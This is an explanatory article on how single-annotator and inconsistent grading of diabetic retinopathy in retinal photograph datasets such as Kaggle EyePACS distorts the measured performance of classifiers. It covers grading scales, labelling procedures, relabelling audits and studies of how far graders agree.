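# Label noise from single annotators in medical imaging benchmarks: how one grader's scores distort measured classifier performance

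## How a retinal photograph gets a severity grade

To test software that classifies medical images, researchers compare its answers with labels that human experts gave the same images. A set of labelled images that many groups use for testing is called a benchmark. Its labels are the reference standard, so a classifier gets credit for matching them even when they are wrong. In many medical benchmarks, each label comes from one person's reading of the image. Experts who read the same image often disagree, so some of these labels must be wrong, and the errors distort the scores of every classifier tested against them. Photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, provide some of the best-documented cases because eye doctors have long graded them for diabetic retinopathy.

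Diabetic retinopathy (DR) is damage that diabetes does to the retina's blood vessels. The American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Diabetic Retinopathy Preferred Practice Pattern* (2019), a guideline for eye doctors, cites an estimate that 93 million people worldwide have it, roughly a third of those with diabetes. A patient can see well and still have disease that needs treatment, so the guideline recommends yearly eye examinations. *Classification of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* (Wu, Fernandez-Loaiza and colleagues, 2013) states that proper management can prevent more than 90% of cases of visual loss. Specialists cannot examine everyone with diabetes every year, so screening programmes photograph the retina, and a grader decides from the picture who needs to see a specialist.

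### What the grader looks for

A fundus photograph is a colour picture of the back of the eye, taken through the pupil. It shows the optic disc, a pale circle where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the arteries and veins that branch out from it. The macula, a darker patch that provides sharp central vision, lies to one side of the disc and has the fovea at its centre. Screening cameras commonly capture a field of about 45 degrees, so the photograph doesn't show the outer retina.

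*Managing Diabetic Retinopathy with Deep Learning* (Dey, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review of image collections, describes the lesions roughly in the order in which they appear. The first are microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the capillary walls that look like red dots. Haemorrhages are small bleeds, and those in the deeper layers of the retina look like dots or blots. Hard exudates are yellowish, sharp-edged deposits of leaked fats and proteins. Cotton wool spots, or soft exudates, are pale, fluffy patches where the blood supply has failed. As more capillaries close, the veins become beaded and intraretinal microvascular abnormalities (IRMA) appear. These are twisted vessel segments within the retina, most of them no more than a quarter as wide as a major vein.

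In the last stage, the retina lacks blood and grows new vessels on its surface. They bleed easily, and the scar tissue that follows can pull the retina loose. The American Academy of Ophthalmology warns that intraretinal microvascular abnormalities (IRMA) can be hard to tell from new vessels, and graders need to distinguish the two to decide whether an eye has reached this stage.

### Five steps, and what separates them

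Most clinics and most public datasets record severity on the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) scale, which runs from 0 to 4.

| Grade | What the grader must find |
|---|---|
| 0, no DR | No abnormality |
| 1, mild | Microaneurysms only |
| 2, moderate | More than microaneurysms alone (for instance haemorrhages, hard exudates or cotton wool spots), but less than severe |
| 3, severe | Any one of: more than 20 haemorrhages in each of the four quadrants; definite venous beading in two or more quadrants; prominent IRMA in one or more quadrants. No sign of proliferative disease |
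| 4, proliferative | New vessels, or bleeding into or just behind the gel that fills the eye |

Doctors call the criteria for grade 3 the 4:2:1 rule, after the number of quadrants in which each sign must appear. Many studies reduce the five grades to two categories, based on whether a patient has referable DR, meaning disease that warrants a specialist. Referable DR usually starts at the moderate grade. Some definitions also count macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina that can occur at any grade and has its own scale. A flat photograph cannot show swelling directly, so graders look for hard exudates close to the fovea.

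One microaneurysm is enough to raise a photograph from grade 0 to grade 1. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in the Google study *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, calculated that a microaneurysm may fill a single pixel or less after software shrinks the photograph to 299 by 299 pixels. Human graders miss microaneurysms even at full resolution. A retina specialist reviewed the cases in which a panel of ophthalmologists had disagreed with an expert consensus, and found that missed microaneurysms were the most common reason. Graders also make the opposite mistake, because dust or a flaw on the camera lens can look just like a microaneurysm. Such a mark appears in the same place in picture after picture, so a grader may repeat the mistake many times.

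One dot can also decide whether an eye is graded mild or moderate. An eye whose only lesions are microaneurysms is mild, but if one of those dots is really a haemorrhage, the eye is moderate. Both lesions are small, round and red, and Krause and colleagues name this distinction as a frequent cause of disagreement. Most studies set the threshold for referral between mild and moderate, so a grader who misjudges the dot changes the yes-or-no label that researchers most often use to score classifiers.

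Part of the trouble lies in the rules. Consider an eye with two microaneurysms and one dot haemorrhage:

- On the ICDR scale as it is normally read, the eye is moderate.
- The Scottish scheme, which Cleland (2023), in *Comparing the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) severity scale*, sets beside it, allows haemorrhages in its lowest disease grade, and the eye stays there.
- A screening study from Oslo, *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading*, used the ICDR scale but counted dot haemorrhages as mild.
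- Messidor, a French public dataset, has a rule of its own based on lesion counts. According to the *Comprehensive Review of Open-Source Fundus Image Databases for Diabetic Retinopathy Diagnosis*, any haemorrhage puts an eye in at least the second of Messidor's three disease grades.

Two datasets can both be graded on the ICDR scale and still put the same eye on opposite sides of the referral threshold. A classifier trained on one and tested on the other would be scored as wrong on that eye, even though no grader made a mistake.

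At the more severe grades, the difficulty is counting lesions and seeing enough of the retina. The ICDR criteria describe what a doctor sees when examining the eye through a widened pupil, and the rule for severe disease refers to all four quadrants. A single photograph centred on the macula shows only part of each. Krause and colleagues report that their specialists could not tell from the written definitions whether such a photograph with numerous haemorrhages was more likely to mean moderate or severe disease, so they first had to agree among themselves on more precise definitions.

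### The research scale behind the clinical one

The ICDR scale is a simplified alternative to the finer scale used in clinical trials. That scale is named after the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study (ETDRS) and dates back to a 1968 meeting of experts at Airlie House, Virginia. According to Wu and colleagues, the grader compares the lesions in stereoscopic photographs of seven fields of each eye with a set of standard photographs, then assigns one of 13 levels, numbered from 10 (no retinopathy) to 85 (severe bleeding, or retinal detachment involving the macula).

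With the standard photographs, some rules depend on how much of a lesion is present, not just whether it is present. In the American Academy of Ophthalmology's glossary, which follows this tradition, haemorrhages alone make an eye moderate only if they exceed those in standard photograph 2A. The eye with one dot haemorrhage would remain mild. Review of Optometry's *Diabetic eye disease*, a guide for optometrists, calls this line between mild and moderate the most significant difference between the two scales. Some research schemes of the same family also separate eyes that the ICDR scale groups together. The scheme in *Sankara Nethralaya Diabetic Retinopathy Epidemiology and Molecular Genetic Study (SN--DREAMS III)*, an Indian study, has separate levels for haemorrhages without microaneurysms, microaneurysms alone, and both together.

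According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology's account of the clinical scale's origin, the vast majority of physicians who treated patients with diabetes did not use the ETDRS system, because it had too many levels and its rules were hard to remember. A workshop in April 2002 agreed on the five steps instead, and *Proposed international clinical diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema disease severity scales* (2003) published them. Its participants wanted a common language for doctors who refer patients to one another. The five steps later became the classes that software has to predict, and the exact position of each boundary matters far more for that task than for referrals.

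### Who writes the label

The cheapest way to label a photograph is to have one person read it once. In an Australian cohort study, *Retinopathy predicts stroke but not myocardial infarction in type 2 diabetes*, one external grader accredited by a national eye research centre assessed all the baseline photographs. Accreditation makes errors rarer, but with a single reading nobody can tell which labels are wrong. The *Comprehensive Review of Open-Source Fundus Image Databases for Diabetic Retinopathy Diagnosis* makes the same criticism of IDRiD, an Indian dataset with one expert annotator, because its users cannot check whether a second expert would have agreed.

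A programme can add a second reader for some of the images. For *Prevalence and risk factors of diabetic retinopathy among Chinese adults*, a survey in a suburb of Shanghai, hospital ophthalmologists graded the photographs of 6,380 people and a senior colleague made random checks. Such checks can expose a careless grader with little extra work, but they don't correct errors in the photographs that the senior colleague doesn't review.

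In a stricter arrangement, two people grade every image and a senior specialist decides where they differ. Sam, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) used this method in Liberia for *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*. Two optometrists graded independently, without seeing the software's output or each other's grades. A retina specialist settled their disagreements and also reviewed the cases of DR they found. This focused the specialist's time on the images most likely to need it, but if both optometrists missed the same haemorrhage and graded the eye as healthy, the specialist never saw the photograph and the mistake became part of the reference standard.

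In majority voting, at least three graders read each image independently, and the label is the grade most of them choose. This removes many random errors. It helps less with faint lesions, because two graders who miss a microaneurysm outvote the one who sees it. If three graders give three different grades, the study needs another rule to choose the label.

Adjudication addresses the problem of the outvoted grader by having graders discuss their disagreements. In Krause and colleagues' procedure, three retina specialists first graded every image alone. They then discussed any image on which they disagreed, partly in writing and partly in live sessions, until they settled on one grade. Discussion lets a grader point out a faint lesion to the others or correct someone who has mistaken dust for disease. Most researchers regard an adjudicated grade as the best label that photographs alone can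 provide. However, images on which all three specialists initially agreed are not reviewed again. The specialists also said they had graded more precisely than doctors do in everyday practice, so an adjudicated grade is a stricter standard than the one clinics use to refer patients.

Reading centres grade photographs as a permanent service, with trained graders, fixed protocols and, often, the ETDRS scale. At the centre in Coimbra, Portugal, which graded the photographs for *Retinal Neurodegeneration in Different Risk Phenotypes of Diabetic Retinal Disease*, two graders independently assessed seven fields per eye and resolved their differences by mutual agreement. They initially agreed on 97% of cases, but this raw percentage is not corrected for agreement by chance, which is considerable when most eyes in a sample share a few grades.

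If one reading takes a minute, a single grade for each of 100,000 photographs takes about 1,700 hours, and a majority of three takes 5,000. Adjudication adds discussion time for the graders in shortest supply. Dey and colleagues report that some regions of India have one ophthalmologist for every 600,000 inhabitants. Krause and colleagues at Google had more than 1.6 million training photographs. They judged it prohibitively expensive to have US-licensed ophthalmologists relabel them all, and adjudicated a separate set of 3,737 for tuning the software.

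Single grades, by contrast, often exist before anyone plans a dataset, because screening services have to grade their patients' photographs. Large collections tend to reuse these grades. The 88,702 photographs that the competition site Kaggle released from the American screening network EyePACS have one grade each.

A label produced for clinical use can also be wrong for an image even when the grader was right, because the grade may describe the whole eye or the patient. EyePACS graders look at three photographs of an eye and give the eye one grade. Krause and colleagues copied that grade to each of the three photographs for training, and acknowledged that it might not fit every one. If the only haemorrhage is at the edge of one photograph, the other two are still labelled "moderate" even though nothing in them justifies it. Other studies label the whole patient by the worse eye.

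Wrong labels in the training data can make a classifier worse, and a test on correct labels will show the damage. If the wrong labels are in the test data instead, they don't change the classifier but make its score inaccurate. This is harder to notice because the score is usually the only evidence that anyone looks at.

### Four ways to keep score

Sensitivity and specificity apply once the five grades have been reduced to two. Sensitivity is the share of referable cases that the classifier calls positive. Specificity is the share of non-referable cases, which can include mild disease, that it calls negative. For example, suppose four of twenty photographs are referable, and a classifier flags three of those four and mistakenly flags two of the other sixteen. Its sensitivity is 3/4, or 75%, and its specificity is 14/16, or 87.5%.

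In this example, one photograph changes sensitivity by 25 percentage points and specificity by about six. Real screening data have the same imbalance, because most people screened are healthy. In Liberia, Sam and colleagues had 1,198 participants with usable photographs, of whom 11 had referable DR by the human reference standard. The software found 10 of the 11, a sensitivity of 90.9%, and cleared 1,183 of the other 1,187, a specificity of 99.7%. The 95% confidence interval for specificity spans less than one point, while the one for sensitivity runs from 58.7% to 100%. With so few positive cases, one wrong label among them would move sensitivity by several points.

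Both figures also depend on the threshold the developer chooses. Most classifiers output a number between 0 and 1 for each image, and an image counts as positive if its number is above the threshold. A lower threshold catches more disease but produces more false alarms. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) summarizes performance over all possible thresholds. It equals the probability that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half.

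For example, a classifier might give three referable photographs scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and seven non-referable photographs scores of 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Pairing each referable photograph with each non-referable one gives 21 pairs. The first two referable photographs score higher than all seven non-referable ones, and the third scores higher than five, so the AUC is 19/21, or about 0.90. A threshold of 0.65 would give this classifier a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 100%, while a threshold of 0.35 would give 100% and 71%. The AUC is the same at both thresholds because it depends only on the order of the scores. A perfect ordering gives an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

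Quadratic-weighted kappa keeps all five grades. It measures agreement beyond chance, and it penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so that confusing "none" with "moderate" costs four times as much as confusing "none" with "mild". The formula is

κ = 1 − (observed penalty) / (penalty expected by chance).

The observed penalty is the sum of the squared differences between each image's label and its prediction. The chance penalty is the sum of the squared differences over every possible pairing of a label with a prediction, divided by the number of images. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

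Suppose the labels of ten photographs are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. One classifier gets eight right, calls one of the 0s a 1, and calls one of the 1s a 2. Its observed penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. The squared differences for all hundred possible pairs of label and prediction add up to 222, so the chance penalty is 22.2 and kappa is 1 − 2/22.2, or 0.91. A second classifier makes one mistake, calling one of the 0s a 2. It assigns each grade as often as the first does, so the chance penalty is again 22.2, but its observed penalty is 4. Its kappa is therefore lower, at 0.82, even though it gets nine photographs right instead of eight.

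## One grade per image: the Kaggle EyePACS dataset and other public collections

The 88,702 EyePACS photographs became public in 2015, when Kaggle invited programmers to write software that grades diabetic retinopathy. EyePACS is a telemedicine network whose clinics send retinal photographs to graders elsewhere. A dataset card on Hugging Face, a site that hosts machine learning data, names the California Healthcare Foundation as the funder. *Cost-Sensitive Regularization for Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Eye Fundus Images* (2020) describes the collection as the largest public one with diabetic retinopathy grades. Researchers without their own hospital data often use it, including a team that tried to reproduce Google's classifier.

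The Kaggle EyePACS dataset has one photograph of each eye for 44,351 patients. Competitors received 35,126 of the photographs with their labels, and the other 53,576 served as the test set. Of the training labels, 25,810 (73%) are grade 0. The rest are 2,443 mild, 5,292 moderate, 873 severe and 708 proliferative. If referral starts at the moderate grade, about one training photograph in five is referable.

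### What Kaggle published about the labels

Kaggle describes the grading in one sentence, followed by a list of the five grades. In the copy on Academic Torrents, *Kaggle Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Training Dataset (DRD)* (2019), the sentence is "A clinician has rated the presence of diabetic retinopathy in each image".

The sentence could mean that one clinician graded the whole collection or that many shared the work, though the size of the collection makes a group more likely. The description omits the number of graders, their qualifications, and whether anyone graded a photograph twice or a senior colleague checked a sample. Second readings would have let users estimate how consistent the grading was. If the labels carried a code for each grader, users could at least look for someone who graded consistently high or low.

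It is also unclear how the clinician handled bad photographs. *An Interpretable Multiple-Instance Approach for the Detection of referable Diabetic Retinopathy* (2021) cites an estimate that 25% of the collection is too blurred, too dark or too bright to grade. Another group checked every photograph by hand, following instructions written for professional graders, and rejected 19.9%. Kaggle's scale has no "ungradable" option, so all these photographs still carry a grade. A 0 may mean that the retina looked healthy or that the clinician could see too little of it to find disease.

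The organisers warned competitors to expect noise in both the images and the labels. They presented this as part of the challenge because they wanted software that would work despite it.

### Three views of an eye, one grade

*EyeArt + EyePACS* (Bhaskaranand, Cuadros and colleagues, 2015) describes how EyePACS grades its patients. Jorge Cuadros works at EyePACS. Clinic staff take eight photographs of each patient, two of the outside of the eyes and three of each retina. The retinal photographs show one view centred on the back of the eye, one towards the nose and one towards the temple. A certified reviewer then fills in an online form for each eye, marking every type of lesion as absent, present or impossible to grade. The severity grade follows from the lesions on the form.

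These reviewers need not be eye doctors. Slides by Cuadros, posted online by Prevent Blindness (2024), describe a pilot in which EyePACS trained and certified two family doctors and a medical technician. Each graded about 85 cases for comparison with expert grades. Nothing connects these three people with the Kaggle labels, but their certification shows that the word "clinician" could include family doctors and medical technicians.

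The three views matter because Kaggle published only one photograph per eye. If its labels are grades for the whole eye, some may rest on lesions outside the published photograph. When such a photograph shows no lesions, a classifier that grades it 0 is right about the image but is scored as wrong. More training would not fix this, because the evidence for the label isn't in the image.

It is not known whether the Kaggle labels were made by copying eye grades onto single photographs. Krause and colleagues describe doing this with a different set of EyePACS photographs, which Google obtained for its own work. The two collections are easy to confuse because researchers call both "EyePACS". For instance, *M-IDoL* (2026) cites a 2016 Google study as the source of the 88,702 Kaggle photographs.

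Read literally, Kaggle's statement that a clinician rated each image suggests that the photographs were graded individually. But EyePACS already had grades from its clinical work, and grading 88,702 photographs again would have been expensive, so Kaggle's labels may be those earlier grades. The published counts don't settle the matter. Bhaskaranand and colleagues analysed 54,324 EyePACS patient visits and found moderate or worse disease in 15.1%, compared with 19.6% of Kaggle's training photographs. If a visit takes its grade from the worse eye, disease should be more common among visits than among eyes. Kaggle's photographs may therefore overrepresent disease, or the labels may follow different rules.

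The Chinese collection ODIR-5K has a similar problem. It gives each patient one set of diagnoses covering both eyes, so a healthy eye can be labelled with the other eye's disease. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) corrects this by using the clinicians' keywords, which the dataset lists separately for each eye. Kaggle published neither the side views nor the lesion forms, so its users have no comparable records for correcting the grades.

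### Ten ophthalmologists grade the photographs again

Checking such labels requires reading the photographs again. In *Improving Medical Image Classification with Label Noise Using Dual-uncertainty Estimation*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2021) had more than ten ophthalmologists reread them for 17 retinal diseases, not just DR. The researchers took the majority opinion for each photograph and called the result Kaggle DR+. For their analysis of DR grades, they selected photographs with only one disease label.

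| Label | Original Kaggle label | Majority of the new readings |
|---|---:|---:|
| No DR (new readings: normal) | 8,001 | 11,739 |
| Mild | 2,978 | 1,068 |
| Moderate | 6,866 | 3,359 |
| Severe | 1,142 | 429 |
| Proliferative | 888 | 190 |
| Another disease | – | 3,036 |
| Total | 19,875 | 19,821 |

The new readers graded 3,978 photographs as moderate or worse DR, 55% fewer than the 8,896 in the original grading. The total number of photographs differs by 54 between the two gradings, too few to affect this comparison.

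Ju and colleagues' table gives totals per grade and doesn't show which photographs changed grade, but the totals give a minimum number of changed labels. At most 8,001 of the 11,739 photographs now labelled normal were grade 0 before, so at least 3,738 lost a diagnosis of DR, or 31% of the selected photographs that the original clinician had called diseased. The 3,036 photographs under "another disease" also have a new label, because Kaggle's scale had no such category. In total, at least 6,774 labels changed, or 34% of the selected photographs. The true number is higher if some photographs moved up a grade while others moved down, since such changes cancel out in the totals.

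Discussions of the Kaggle set repeatedly put the share of wrong labels at 30% to 40%, a range that includes the 34% figure. Ju and colleagues quote this range as an existing estimate, not their own result, and cite only the Kaggle competition page for it. The description from that page, as Academic Torrents reproduces it, mentions noise but gives no percentage. *Cost-Sensitive Regularization for Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Eye Fundus Images* and Dey and colleagues both describe the collection's labels as noisy, also without giving a figure. None of these sources provides a measurement to support the estimate.

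The 34% can't be used as an error rate for the whole collection. By the original labels, only 40% of the selected photographs are grade 0, compared with 73% of the training set, and moderate grades are more than twice as common. The selection therefore overrepresents photographs whose grades had the most room to fall. The new "another disease" category also inflates the count. If an eye has glaucoma and no DR, the clinician who graded it 0 for DR was correct, but its label still changes. Without that category, the minimum falls to 3,738 of 16,785 photographs, or 22%.

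### Whether the new labels are better

Labels are usually better when more readers grade the image, and Ju and colleagues treat the original grades as the noisy ones. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) do the same in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, which uses Kaggle DR+ to test training methods meant to tolerate label errors. The assumption is reasonable for many of the photographs. In one published example, the original label is moderate, but three ophthalmologists each graded the eye as mild.

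In a less reassuring example, the original clinician had graded an eye as having proliferative DR. Two ophthalmologists then read the same photograph. One also recorded proliferative disease, together with a hole in the macula and signs of high blood pressure. The other recorded a macular problem and signs of high blood pressure, but no DR. The majority label became "others", which omits the proliferative disease that two of the three graders had recorded.

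Krause and colleagues compared majority votes with adjudicated grades and found that discussion raised a grade more often than it lowered one. The shift towards normal in Kaggle DR+ could therefore come from a clinician who graded too high, from new readers who missed small lesions, or from both.

The side views are another possible explanation. If the original clinician saw three photographs of an eye and the new readers saw one, the new readers would find less disease even if nobody made a mistake. Nakayama, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) write in *Diabetic retinopathy classification for supervised machine learning algorithms* that the ICDR scale tends to underestimate disease in photographs because they show less of the retina than a full examination. Both labels might then be correct, the old one for the whole eye and the new one for the single photograph. The new label would be fairer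 for scoring software that is given only that photograph, but the old one would be safer for deciding whether a patient needs a specialist.

Ju and colleagues trained one classifier on the original labels and another on the majority labels, then tested both on 1,152 photographs with what they call golden standard labels. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of cases in a class that the classifier finds with the share of its answers for that class that are correct. F1 was 45.4% with the original labels and 51.1% with the majority labels. This is evidence in favour of the majority labels, but the golden standard came from the same relabelling project. If the project's ophthalmologists shared a habit, such as ignoring a lone faint dot, the classifier trained on the majority labels would learn it, and the resulting errors would be scored as correct.

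The original labels probably contain many errors, and Kaggle DR+ probably corrects a good part of them while adding some of its own. Measuring how many errors it corrects and how many it adds would require adjudicated grades for a random sample of the collection, ideally with the missing side views.

Other groups have regraded parts of the set with a single reader. For *A deep learning model for classification of diabetic retinopathy* (2021), one retina specialist in Colombia chose 3,209 Kaggle photographs and labelled each as referable or not. The specialist may well have been more skilled than the original clinician, but each new label still depends on one person's judgment.

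Behar's *Multisource domain training with retinal expert-in-the-loop* describes a larger regrading effort across six public datasets, including EyePACS. One specialist reviewed 3,984 photographs without seeing their existing labels and changed 2,592 of the labels, or 65%. The researchers had picked photographs on which a trained classifier disagreed with the label, so 65% isn't an error rate for the datasets. The changes affected 2.8% of all 91,984 training photographs, and the specialist would have changed more than that if they had regraded the rest.

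### Who graded the other public datasets

The Kaggle dataset is unusually large, but as with many other public collections, its users know little about the graders. The table below covers the collections researchers most often use alongside it. Image counts and numbers of graders come from Dey and colleagues' review unless the entry cites another source. "No number given" means the review lists none, though the dataset's original paper may.

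| Dataset | Who graded it | Kind of label |
|---|---|---|
| Kaggle EyePACS, USA (88,702 images) | "A clinician", according to Kaggle | **Single grade**, grader unidentified |
| APTOS 2019, India (5,590 images, 3,662 public) | No number given; *M-IDoL* names only Aravind Eye Hospital, which curated the images | **Not stated** |
| IDRiD, India (516 images) | One expert, according to the *Comprehensive Review of Open-Source Fundus Image Databases* | **Single grade** |
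| Messidor, France (1,200 images) | No number given | **Not stated** |
| Messidor-2, France (1,748 images) | Three retina specialists, in grades that Google researchers added later | Adjudicated grade |
| DDR, China (13,673 images) | Seven graders | Readings per image **not stated** |
| DeepDRiD, China (2,128 images, 1,702 public) | No number given | **Not stated** |
| DRTiD | Community health workers first, then experts, according to Ma and colleagues | First label plus expert consensus |
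| BRSET, Brazil (16,266 images) | One grader | **Single grade** |

A dataset with several graders may still have only one grade per photograph. DDR's seven graders may all have read every image, or they may have divided the 13,673 images among themselves. If they divided them, each label is a single grade that depends partly on which grader read the photograph. BRSET had one grader, whose labels are likely to be more consistent, but any habit of that grader affects all 16,266 of them. If the grader tends to call small haemorrhages microaneurysms, a classifier trained on BRSET can learn to do the same and be scored as correct on BRSET's own test images. The later Brazilian collection mBRSET, with 5,164 photographs from a handheld camera, had three graders.

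Published summaries of these datasets don't always match. Nakayama and colleagues list Messidor among the collections graded on the five-step ICDR scale, but Dey and colleagues list it as having four grades, which fits Messidor's own rules. A researcher who relied on the wrong summary would treat two different definitions of disease as the same.

Messidor-2 has the best-documented labels in the table. Its photographs came without DR grades, and the ones used today were added later. Baselight's *MESSIDOR-2 DR Grades*, a copy of the page where the Google researchers released those grades, states that the three specialists adjudicated DR severity, macular oedema and whether each photograph was gradable. The set has 1,748 photographs, about a fiftieth as many as Kaggle's, so it suits testing better than training. *Cost-Sensitive Regularization for Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Eye Fundus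 Images* uses it for testing alongside the Kaggle labels.

DRTiD includes both the health workers' first labels and the experts' consensus, so researchers can measure how often the first reading was wrong. APTOS 2019 does not allow this check, although classifiers score very high on it.

A large dataset can have more than one reader per image. JustRAIGS, a public collection for glaucoma screening, has 101,423 photographs, more than the Kaggle set. According to *Task-Agnostic Noisy Label Detection via Standardized Loss Aggregation* (2026), two graders judged whether an eye needed referral, and a glaucoma specialist decided when they disagreed. This yes-or-no judgment takes less of a grader's time than choosing among five grades of DR. The same paper still treats some of the labels as uncertain, because borderline eyes are hard to classify even with three readers.

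### Identical photographs under different diagnoses

If a dataset accidentally contains the same photograph twice with different labels, even users without medical knowledge can tell that at least one label is wrong, and nobody has to grade the image again.

In *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation*, Sourav, Miti and Mony (2026) looked for such copies in a public collection of 5,318 photographs from two eye hospitals in Faridpur, Bangladesh. The photographs are sorted into nine classes, including DR, glaucoma, myopia and healthy. The dataset's creators state that experts oversaw the labelling, but don't report how many annotators there were or how closely they agreed. Sourav and colleagues computed a digital fingerprint of each file and of its pixels, so that only exact copies would match.

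Sourav and colleagues found 464 groups of identical photographs filed under more than one diagnosis. These groups contained 942 photographs, or 17.7% of the collection. In 167 groups the same photograph appeared as both glaucoma and healthy, and in 147 as both glaucoma and myopia. The conflicts affected 35.8% of the myopia class and 26.5% of the glaucoma class, but only 3.9% of the DR photographs. The researchers had no reference for deciding which label was right, so they deleted all 942 photographs.

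The audit shows that the labels conflict, but not why. Two experts may have disagreed about the same eye, someone may have filed copies under both glaucoma and myopia for a patient who had both, or a clerk may have put files in the wrong folder. Disagreement between experts can hardly explain all the conflicts, because two experts who read the same photographs would agree on many of them, which should leave many copies with matching labels. After removing the conflicting groups, the auditors found only six surplus copies. Either someone had already removed the matching duplicates, or something other than a second reading produced most of the conflicts.

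Whatever their cause, the conflicts limit the accuracy a classifier can reach. A classifier that gives the same answer for identical pixels will be marked wrong at least once in each of the 464 groups. Its accuracy on all 5,318 photographs therefore cannot exceed 91.3%, even if it grades every retina correctly. The 17.7%, like Kaggle DR+'s 34%, is not an error rate, because one label in a conflicting pair may be correct. The audit also couldn't detect a wrong label on any photograph that appears only once.

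## How far graders disagree about the same photograph

The conflicting labels in the Bangladeshi collection could reflect disagreement between experts or clerical errors. To measure only disagreement between graders, researchers have several people grade the same photographs without seeing one another's grades, then compare the results.

In *Variability in Grading Diabetic Retinopathy Using Retinal Photography*, Teoh, Wong and colleagues (2023) had eleven people grade the same 200 photographs from diabetic screening visits at a Singapore hospital. Each grader scored every photograph on the ICDR scale or marked it as too poor to grade. The graders were three retinal specialists, three residents (doctors training as ophthalmologists), three family doctors who graded fewer than ten such photographs a year, and two medical students who had never graded any. They had a set of standard photographs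 to refer to but received no training for the task.

The researchers compared each person's grades with a reference standard and measured how well members of each group agreed with one another. They used Gwet's coefficient, which is related to kappa and interpreted the same way.

| Group | Each member against the reference | Members with one another |
|---|---|---:|
| Retinal specialists | 0.720, 0.841, 0.848 | 0.628 |
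| Ophthalmology residents | 0.549, 0.574, 0.677 | 0.655 |
| Family doctors | 0.377, 0.608, 0.613 | 0.536 |
| Medical students | 0.205, 0.489 | 0.446 |

The reference was the majority grade of the same three specialists, or the most senior specialist's grade when all three differed. Each specialist's score against it is therefore inflated, because it partly compares them with their own answers. The specialists' agreement with one another, 0.628, isn't inflated in this way, and it is slightly lower than the residents'. That doesn't show that residents grade as accurately as specialists, because graders can agree on a wrong answer. The effect of inexperience is clearer further down the table, where one student reached only 0.205 against the reference.

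### Most of the agreement is about healthy eyes

In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, Grzybowski, Brona and colleagues (2022) tested three specialists in Poland who treated retinal disease but had little practice in grading screening photographs, because the country has never had a national screening programme. Each specialist read 1,501 photographs from 335 patients and gave each eye one grade. All three gave the same grade to 385 eyes (58%), which accounted for 56% of the photographs. Two of the three agreed on another 256 eyes, and all three differed on 28.

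Agreement was much worse for diseased eyes. Grouped by the grade that most of the specialists chose, all three agreed on 361 of 510 eyes with no DR (71%), 20 of 82 eyes with mild DR (24%), and 4 of 49 eyes with anything worse (8%). Most eyes in the sample were healthy, so the overall 58% mainly reflects the specialists' agreement on normal retinas.

With only two classes, referable (moderate or worse) and not referable, all three graders agreed on 588 of 669 eyes, or 88%. Counted by patient, they disagreed on 26 of 335, a large number given that only 36 patients had referable disease by the final grades.

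Grzybowski and colleagues also left out every patient for whom at least one specialist judged the photographs too poor to grade. Graders would probably have disagreed most about those photographs, so agreement across all the clinic's photographs would have been lower.

### Trained readers on the finer scale

Readers at reading centres have the training that the Polish specialists lacked, but they usually work with the ETDRS scale, whose steps are smaller. The usual benchmark for their agreement is from the ETDRS trial itself, reported in *Fundus photographic risk factors for progression of diabetic retinopathy* (1991). The trial's trained readers agreed exactly on 53% of eyes and to within one step on 88%. A one-step difference often doesn't change the referral decision. For example, levels 43 and 47 both count as moderate on the ICDR scale.

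*Comparison of montage with conventional stereoscopic seven-field photographs* (Nguyen, Vigil and colleagues, 2019) cites these figures beside its own. Its three certified graders read 50 eyes, and every pair agreed exactly on 64% of them. *Comparison of Ultra-Widefield Imaging and Standard Imaging* (Domalpally, Barrett and colleagues, 2021) used readers at the University of Wisconsin's reading centre who had more than ten years' experience. They agreed exactly on 54% of standard photographs and within one step on 82%, about the same as the readers of thirty years earlier.

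Two years later the same centre reported much higher agreement. In Duncan, Barrett and colleagues (2023), *Comparison of Standard 7-Field, Clarus, and Optos Ultrawidefield Imaging Systems*, pairs of certified graders agreed exactly on 96% of standard image sets. About half the eyes in that study had mild disease, whereas the 2021 sample included at least ten eyes from every level of the scale, and moderately severe disease was the most common category. The easier mix in the later study may explain part of the difference, but neither paper investigates this. The 53% is therefore a poor guide to how often trained graders will agree on another set of eyes.

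In *Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale* (2018), Domalpally, Trane and colleagues at the Wisconsin centre graded 129 eyes by three methods: a single reader, the majority of three or more readers, and two readers with a senior colleague to settle their differences. They repeated each method in full to check whether the final grades matched.

Weighted kappa was above 0.8 for all three methods and highest for the majority grade. This is the best evidence in favour of single grades, but it comes from very experienced readers whose consistency the centre monitors. Nothing comparable is known about the graders of most public datasets. The comparison also measures the repeatability of each method, not its accuracy.

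The majority method had a drawback too, since it left about 14 of the 129 eyes (11%) ungradable, compared with 1.5% for each of the other methods. Domalpally and colleagues recommended two readers with adjudication because that method gave high agreement and lost little data.

### What the graders missed, and what the camera missed

Missed microaneurysms were the most common cause of disagreement in Google's study. The Wisconsin comparisons show how much the photograph itself contributes to such misses. In 2021, Domalpally and colleagues compared gradable pictures of 166 eyes, each photographed with both a standard camera and an ultra-widefield camera, which captures most of the retina in one picture. Graders gave the two pictures of an eye the same grade only 49% of the time, even when they looked at the same region of the retina.

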